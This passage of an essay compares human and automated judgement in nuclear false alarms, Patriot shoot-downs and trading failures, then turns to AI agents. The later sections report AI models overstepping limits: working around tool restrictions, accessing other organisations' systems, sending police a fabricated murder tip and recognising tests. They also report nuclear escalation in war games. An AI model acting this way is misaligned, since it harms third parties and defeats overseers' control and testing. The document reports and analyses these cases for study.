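| NORAD, November 1979 | Fires | Does not fire | Testing software on a separate computer |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Fires | Does not fire | An automatic check of outgoing messages |
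| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | A second satellite with a different view |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Fires | Might fire, since the rocket was real | Passing on Norway's letter |

The first rule fails every time. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command had a similar rule for a less dangerous action. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of attack, and he did so on 3 and 6 June. The alerts did little harm because crews who had started their engines could shut them down again. Hart and Goldwater defended the alert as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Even so, the command later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before ordering an alert.

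The second rule would have handled three of the five cases correctly without any human judgement. It could have failed in 1995, because a satellite covering the Norwegian Sea would have detected a real rocket launch and seemed to confirm the radar's false warning. A second sensor can expose a faulty instrument but not the purpose of a real object. To avoid firing in 1995, a machine would have needed either Norway's letter or an added instruction to wait until it could calculate where the rocket would land.

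The B-59 incident suggests that fixed rules are sometimes safer than human judgment. According to another captain in the squadron, the submarines' orders allowed them to use the nuclear torpedo if depth charges ruptured the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. B-59's hull was intact and the submarine was underwater. A machine that followed those orders exactly would not have fired, while Savitsky, if Orlov remembered correctly, was ready to go beyond them. But the same machine would have fired if a practice charge had accidentally cracked the hull, and it could not have considered that the Americans might only be signalling.

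Petrov's reasoning could also have been written as a rule, such as "ignore any attack of fewer than 50 missiles". That rule would have been right in 1983, but an enemy who learned of it could send 49 missiles first, aimed at the command posts. People can be just as predictable, but they can change their minds when the circumstances look wrong.

### Automation that catches false alarms

These cases are a good argument for more automation in detecting false alarms. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers had to work out by telephone that the sensors had detected nothing, while Brzezinski prepared to call the president. A program that automatically compared the displays with the raw sensor data would have found the mismatch within seconds and warned officers of an equipment fault instead of an attack.

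NORAD's repairs after 1980 were largely of this kind. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of each message and attaches it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ, as they almost certainly will if a chip has changed a zero to a two. Engineers also stopped using the format of a real attack warning for test messages, and installed an alarm that sounds whenever NORAD sends a real warning. Before that, NORAD staff could not see what their system was sending to the other command posts.

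*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning tools that use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. It suggests that AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones and look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a failing sensor. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation could give leaders more time in a crisis.

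Faster checking would also reduce missed actions, because officers who spend ten minutes looking for a broken chip have less attention for anything else. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers' handling of the false data in June 1980, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of errors.

The argument does not justify letting the machine decide. Each of the five false warnings had a different cause, and designers had not prepared well enough for any of them. In 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction" might some day produce a false alert. Software trained on past alarms would be best at catching repeats. Agahi also argues that a system may detect a launch reliably but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

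A filter that silently discards signals it classifies as false could also discard signals of a real attack. A safer filter would show officers each doubtful signal and the reason it was flagged.

People helped cause the false alarms as well as stop them. They ran tests on a live warning system and failed to pass on notices that would have explained the depth charges and the rocket. Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of any irretrievable action, which acknowledged only the part people played in stopping the alarms.

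### What the near misses prove

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, including several crises without false warnings, such as the confrontations between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people thought. They argue that individuals prevented disaster several times, often against instructions, and that the world was lucky. Petrov was on duty that night only because he was covering for someone else, and only B-59 carried a third officer whose consent the captain needed.

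Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, reviewed the close calls since 1945 and concluded that none came close to nuclear war. On this view, the safeguards worked and writers have exaggerated the danger. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of nuclear alarmism and suggests that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis. Hart and Goldwater had similarly written of the June 1980 alerts that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because the human part of the system corrected the mechanical part.

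The two sides disagree partly about what counts as "the system". Air forces put trained officers at warning consoles to question the machine's warnings, and the officers who did so in 1980 were doing their jobs. Petrov's decision is harder to credit to the system, because his instructions were to pass the warning on. But his decision prevented a nuclear war only if everyone above him would have made the wrong decision after receiving the warning.

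In November 1962, a British and an American contact in Moscow received the same false warning of a Soviet attack, and only the American passed it on. The signal belonged to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for both countries, who was to warn of an imminent attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. It came after Soviet security had arrested him. The British officer, Gervase Cowell, guessed that the arrest explained the signal and told nobody in London. The American told his superiors, who made further checks. Neither choice led to any reported alert. This is only one case, and it allowed hours rather than minutes for checking, but it shows that withholding a false warning was not the only safe response.

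Tertrais's argument is more convincing for the NORAD alarms, because several independent sensors contradicted the displays and many steps remained before a launch. Sagan objects that the same alarms might have been more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. The B-59 incident is the strongest evidence for Lewis and colleagues' argument, since it combined a crisis, a lost radio link and a weapon that the people on board could use.

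Both sides also work from an incomplete list of close calls. Bennett, a political scientist, points out that secrecy biases the known set and that the true number is presumably higher. For example, the public did not learn for decades about the false alert of 28 May 1980, a minor forerunner of those in June. General Valery Yarynich, who worked on Soviet nuclear command, spoke of frequent false alarms there, but there appears to be no public, official Soviet count like the American one.

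More fundamentally, we can study only histories in which no nuclear war followed. Imagine 100 worlds that each have five serious alarms, and suppose each alarm has a 20% chance of starting a war that no historians survive. About 33 of the worlds would avoid war (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Historians in those worlds would find that all five alarms ended safely, just as they probably would if the risk were only 0.1% per alarm, and could easily conclude that the safeguards were excellent.

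Survival is still some evidence of lower risk, because a low-risk world is more likely to have historians. In this example it favours the lower risk by about three to one, which is weak evidence that the risk is 200 times smaller. A real nuclear war might have left survivors and records, which would make the bias less severe than in the example.

The conference counts avoid most of this problem, because people survive to record a warning that reaches a threat assessment conference. Over 18 months, American duty officers evaluated 147 possible threats, and four conferences, about one in 37, went to the next level. One of the four, on 3 June 1980, was called by the duty officer mainly to close the incident. The first human check therefore worked well in peacetime.

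The counts are much weaker evidence of how reliably the next conference stops false warnings. All four warnings that reached it stopped there, but if each had had a 50% chance of going on to the president, all four would still have stopped about 6% of the time. No American warning in those figures tested a president's judgement, and none came during a crisis like that of October 1962, when the officers on B-59 had no such conference to join.

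## Systems that act without waiting for approval

The officers who questioned false nuclear warnings had minutes to do so. Air-defence batteries and share-trading programs can act within seconds, and people may discover a mistake only after the system has repeated it many times.

### Damage potential

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on the hazard of its task, which varies with the warhead and the target, and on its rate of fire, ammunition supply and range. It also depends on how long people take to notice the failure, work out what to do and get a command through. Because identical copies share software flaws, Scharre advises armed forces to add up the damage potential of all the copies in use at once.

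He gives no formula, but a rough one would be

damage potential = *N* × *h* × (the smaller of *M* and *r* × *t*)

Here *h* is the harm from each wrong strike, *r* is the number of wrong strikes per hour, *t* is the hours until correction, *M* is the number of shots the weapon carries and *N* is the number of copies with the flaw. A faulty weapon stops when someone corrects it or when it runs out of ammunition, whichever comes first. Greater reach increases *r*, because a weapon that searches a wider area comes across more things it could mistake for a target.

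Scharre applies this reasoning to the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition and two imaginary radar-hunting drones, one of which needs approval before each strike. He supposes that all four have the same seeker, with a flaw that makes it mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones. Suppose a commander has 20 of each weapon, the Harpies and drones are already in the air, and each drone carries four missiles.

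| Weapon | Who or what picks each target | Wrong strikes before anyone can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| HARM | An operator, before each launch | About 1, since operators can stop launching |
| Harpy | The weapon | Up to 20, if nobody can recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | An operator, using data from the drone | About 1, since operators can refuse the next request |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | Up to 80 |

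The low figures depend on operators firing one missile at a time and noticing the first mistake. If the operators, like the drone, cannot tell a civilian radar from a military one, requiring their approval might not reduce the damage.

A shared flaw can also make all the mistakes happen at once. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance per day of ordering a wrong strike, independently of the others. Together they would order about ten a day, and almost never more than 25. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of a program make no mistakes for 999 days, and then each launches one wrong strike on the same day. Over the 1,000 days, the operators would order about 10,000 wrong strikes, while the copies would launch 1,000, all on that one day.

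The autonomous weapons therefore do less harm in total, unless each strike in the mass failure does more than ten times the harm of a scattered one. That could happen in a crisis, because a neighbouring state might accept one stray missile as an accident but would probably treat a thousand as an invasion. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, so its greater potential for damage does not determine which is safer.

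### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. It has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which an operator must authorise each shot. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a Patriot engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. The Army first advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it.

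On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery was in semi-automatic mode, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Friendly aircraft carry a device that answers a radio query with a code, but the Tornado did not answer. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

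The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found many contributing causes. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification device had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the sky. American investigators concluded that the battery's crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

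If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. They had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would double-check before any launch, but the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April it reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But standby was the only thing preventing a battery in automatic mode from firing at the reported missile. When the crew brought its launchers to ready, the battery fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile. The jet's pilot,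 Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The commanders had in effect added a requirement for human approval, and the officer gave that approval without realising it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unfair.

Accounts of the second shoot-down differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a military investigation's finding that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. If so, the second battery's agreement was a weak check, because both batteries ran the same kind of software.

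### Why a tiny error rate still killed people

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. About 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft.

The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what it is measured against. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. Measured against sorties, the rate was one mistaken shoot-down per 20,500. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, since one flight might pass several batteries. If there were two million such encounters, the system made a fatal error in one in a million.

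Over two million encounters, even one error in a million produces two mistaken shoot-downs. Patriot's two made up a large share of its engagements because Iraq fired so few missiles at the areas Patriot was defending. If Iraq had fired 900, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of the total. Scharre warns that officials can easily misjudge such figures. A weapon that was right 99.99% of the time in tests would seem safe, yet it would wrongly fire about 200 times over two million encounters.

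A weapon's rate of mistaken firings therefore depends on the traffic around it as well as on its software. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, not a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control. According to MIT Technology Review, the board also suggested that the coalition had deployed too many batteries because of flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength. The extra batteries would have led to more encounters with friendly aircraft, while the number of enemy missiles stayed the same.

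The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements with Iraqi missiles as certain successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition. Nobody knows how many people the missiles would have killed without Patriot, so there is no reliable estimate of lives saved to compare with the three deaths from the shoot-downs.

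### Did people limit the damage?

Scharre argues that people failed to prevent the two shoot-downs but stopped many more from following. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot would probably have repeated the Tornado error, because the conditions that caused it were likely to recur. He writes that humans were in the loop both times, although by his own account the second battery was in automatic mode.

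After the first mistaken shoot-down, commanders put the launchers on standby, which did not prevent the second. After the second, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific approval, and they did not fire again in that war. Neither of these command decisions depended on crews approving each shot. Commanders could have switched off an autonomous battery just as well, if they could still communicate with it. The damage also stayed small because the mistakes came ten days apart. If the software had misidentified 20 aircraft in an hour, crews might have stopped many of the shots or approved them all.

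People can also repeat a mistake quickly. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. Air Data News cites reports that a single jet fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. If those reports are right, having a pilot in the jet did not prevent the first mistake from being repeated twice.

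Public accounts of other recent losses also do not show that an autonomous weapon caused them. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another in December 2024. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. No military appears to have published error rates for the autonomous weapons it has used in recent wars. The best-documented failures of fast autonomous systems come from finance.

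### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software used a signal that had once switched on the old code, so when trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running that code again.

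The old code originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. A change in 2005 disconnected the counter that made it stop, and nobody retested the code. Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

People were on the loop throughout, but they could not work out what was happening. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but staff did not usually read such messages. Senior staff saw huge holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing automatically enforced the limit. Technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which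 activated the old code on those servers as well.

Knight's technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the program kept trading. The firm had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the program before looking for the cause would have stopped the losses from growing. An automatic limit would have been better still, because a program can compare a total with a limit much faster than a person can work out why the total is rising.

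### When rival systems react to one another

Knight's losses came from a fault inside one company. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, different companies' programs worsened one another's effects, although each may have been doing what its owner intended.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold them at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

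High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They then began selling to one another and to other buyers, which raised the trading volume. The selling program sold faster in response, as CNNMoney (2010) reports. For example, if computers passing the same contracts back and forth raise the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute. The program uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb, but this extra trading brings in no new buyers.

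By 2:45 p.m. the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points, and the market briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. Some shares and funds traded at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. it had nearly recovered. An automatic system had stopped a fall that other automatic systems had made worse, and it did so faster than any committee could have met and agreed on a halt.

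The causes are still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by selling aggressively as buyers withdrew. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said he was at least partly responsible for the conditions that led to the crash.

Rival firms do not share their trading programs, so nobody can test in advance how all of them will behave together. Armed forces have even more reason for secrecy. Suppose one country's patrol drone approaches any unknown aircraft to identify it, and another country's drone fires at anything that comes within five kilometres. Both drones may pass every test at home, but the second will fire on the first when they meet. A competitor who can predict a program's reactions can also provoke them deliberately.

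After the crash, the SEC worked with the exchanges on automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far. On one day in August 2015, these pauses took effect more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out that war has no outside authority that can halt all sides, so each military would have to build its own limits. A trading halt stops all traders at the same moment, so none of them loses by stopping. Limiting weapons is harder because a country that pauses its own cannot be sure that its enemy will do the same. Militaries also cannot undo a missile strike the way exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices.

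### The case for speed

The main argument for autonomous weapons is speed. Suppose 20 rockets will hit a base 60 seconds after its radar detects them. Tracking takes 10 seconds and an interceptor needs 15 to reach its target, which leaves 35 seconds for approvals. If each approval takes five seconds, one operator can approve only seven shots, and 13 rockets get through. Three operators might keep up, but the attacker could then fire 40 rockets. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval.

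Failing to act can do much more damage than acting wrongly. The missile that Patriot failed to intercept at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people, more than nine times as many as Patriot's two mistaken shoot-downs in 2003. Faulty software caused the failure at Dhahran, rather than a hesitant operator, and The Register (2004) reports that the corrected version arrived the day after the attack. But an operator who approves a shot too late can cause the same kind of loss.

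The Air Force's restriction after the second shoot-down in 2003 created this danger. Hawley judged that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission, so the rule in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but if it had, the restriction that protected friendly aircraft might have led to more deaths than the two shoot-downs did.

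A military can gain speed without giving a weapon unlimited freedom. An officer could approve a response to a whole salvo at once, covering one part of the sky for two minutes, which would be autonomous control with a narrow scope of authorisation. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells, instead requires a person to approve each target. Its software tracks the threats and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, so the operator only has to check the target and press a button. This works only while attacks come slowly enough for the operator to keep up.

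Scharre sees much less need for autonomy outside missile defence. A person on foot moves so slowly that asking for approval before firing is little disadvantage, and an attack on a fixed target usually leaves time for approval too. Approval is harder to get when an uncrewed weapon loses contact with its operators, but Scharre suggests that the crew of a nearby aircraft could still approve its strikes over a short-range link that is hard to jam.

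Designers must decide in advance what the weapon will do if that link fails as well, and Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can exploit whichever option the designers choose. Jamming a fail-safe weapon protects every target that nobody has yet approved. If the weapon is fail-deadly, the enemy can use jamming to choose when it starts operating without human approval.

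## AI agents as decision-makers

The Patriot batteries and Knight Capital's trading program followed rules that people had written, even when the results were disastrous. An AI agent is given a goal instead. A language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text, reads the goal and chooses a first action. The agent carries out that action through tools its operators have connected, such as a web browser or a payment account, then reads the result and chooses the next action. It can therefore handle situations no programmer foresaw, but it can also fail in ways that a fixed-rule system mostly cannot.

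### How agents fail differently

An AI agent may do something its operators never considered, whereas Knight's old code could only send orders, and sent too many. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, on real websites, the company's Claude models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their own tool for reading web pages.

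Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". The term covers cases where Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Unlike a thermostat, which does not look for another source of heat when the boiler breaks, an agent may try to get around a restriction, so operators cannot assume that a limit they meant as a gate will stop it.

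An agent that persists too far is still doing its assigned task, whereas in what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, a model pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a change to a program. Excessive persistence is hard to train away because users want the agent to persist when the obstacle is only a broken link.

Agents are also harder to test. An air-defence computer processes recorded radar tracks as it would real ones, but a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail and attempted murder, Haiku often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation, and did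 not publish them in full.

An AI agent can act on real systems after being told that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

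Copies of an agent share its dispositions, just as copies of any program share its bugs. Unlike a bug, a tendency to push past restrictions cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. It may also lead one copy to submit a form and another to avoid a fee, so people may not recognise that both actions come from the same fault.

### What agents might do better

An agent's flexibility could also prevent some of the errors behind past false alarms. In 1995, for example, an agent with access to diplomatic mail might have found Norway's letter about its research rocket and shown it to the Russian radar crew within seconds.

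Agents also do not get tired or frightened. An agent's judgement would be as good or bad in Brzezinski's place at three in the morning, or in Captain Savitsky's aboard B-59, as at any other time.

Experiments are needed to test whether AI agents would judge a nuclear crisis more accurately and steadily than people, and most so far have been text-based war games.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

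In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both players went through the same three steps in every turn:

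1. *Reflection.* The model assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own skill at forecasting.
2. *Forecast.* It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. *Decision.* It announced a move, then privately chose its real one, which could be different, and explained the choice.

The players moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Territory shifted towards the player with the more forceful move, and a large enough lead won the game. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more forceful. Only the player who had made the move knew that it was an accident.

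Players launched tactical nuclear strikes, which are aimed at military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one player threatened strategic strikes, which are aimed at cities, in 76% of the games. The 95% figure may be slightly too high because it counts every move that scored at least as high as a tactical strike, including some that were only threats.

The rates for individual models are lower than the rates for games, since one player was enough for a game to count. The figures for games won exclude games a model played against itself.

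| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full strategic war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a lesser move.

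Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest move any of them made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In the nine games with no deadline except a 40-turn limit, it crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time and lost to every other model. In the 12 games that ended after a stated number of turns, between 12 and 20, it crossed the threshold every time and won most of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical strike and won.

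GPT-5.2 was far more willing to use nuclear weapons in games with a deadline. This weakens the hope that agents would stay calm where people panic. A president who has to decide before enemy warheads land would also face a deadline, with only minutes to choose. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The models' forecasts were fairly accurate on average. Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. But between 6% and 11% of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of these came just before a nuclear strike. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real attack. It then predicted another threat, but GPT-5.2's move that turn ended in full strategic war.

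Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players could have told their opponents that a move was unintended, but some exploited the confusion instead. In several games, Claude reasoned that an accident its opponent mistook for a deliberate move could provide cover for real nuclear posturing.

### How far to trust the games

The rules of Payne's game favoured force. Territory decided the winner, deaths did not affect the score, and a player who conceded anything lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Payne calls it puzzling and somewhat alarming that the models never used their options to concede, but this is less puzzling if they were simply playing to win.

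The instructions also pushed the models toward escalation, but did not determine what they did. In one scenario, both players were told that backing down would look like weakness. Another included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Gemini chose full strategic war on the fourth turn of that scenario. In a different game of the same scenario, Claude began by pulling its forces back, because acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. Petrov had similarly doubted his warning in 1983.

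*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use with a very different test. It gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts. In the half about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

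GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 moves. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A model that almost never recommends nuclear use when asked once could still use nuclear weapons in about half of long crises. Nuclear use in 95% of games would require a chance of about 9% per move, so the competition, scoring and deadlines probably account for the difference.

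Jensen and colleagues also tested consistency by asking every question five times with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of questions. For 24% of questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Asking several copies of a model and taking the majority view would filter out some recommendations that arise by chance. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on a certain question 20% of the time, purely by chance, the probability that at least three of five copies recommend it is only about 6%. But if the model always recommends a threat on that question, the vote will change nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

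The country a model was advising affected the rate of nuclear options more than the wording did. The rate averaged 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised it by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their real nuclear policies differ.

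Both studies followed work from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be.

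That comparison with experts is unusual. No people played Payne's game, and generals competing for territory against a deadline might also have used nuclear weapons. No people answered the benchmark's questions either, so neither study can show that models are more warlike than human leaders would be under the same rules.

None of these games had real stakes, and the models could probably detect that. They might have used nuclear weapons more freely because nobody would die, or held back more than they would in a real crisis if they treated the game as a safety test. Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, so his percentages are weak evidence about current systems. His more lasting result is that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

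### Agents on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test that involved inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page had a form for tips, and Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

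Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude could therefore send the tip without breaking a rule, and its operators had authorised more than they realised.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because, according to their records, it was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The potential damage was small because the agent sent only one message and the website's handling of spam contained it. If the agent had sent a convincing tip every day, it could have sent 72 before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

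One of the four cases of unauthorised access, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test sessions and found the other three cases, but the search missed a set of sessions that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth case in August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator.

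Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but less than one might expect from a search this large, because few of the sessions gave Claude a chance to do this kind of harm. Using Claude to check Claude also risks a common-cause failure, since the reviewer may overlook the same things as the agent.

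The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate should be lower in ordinary use because the public versions have those safeguards.

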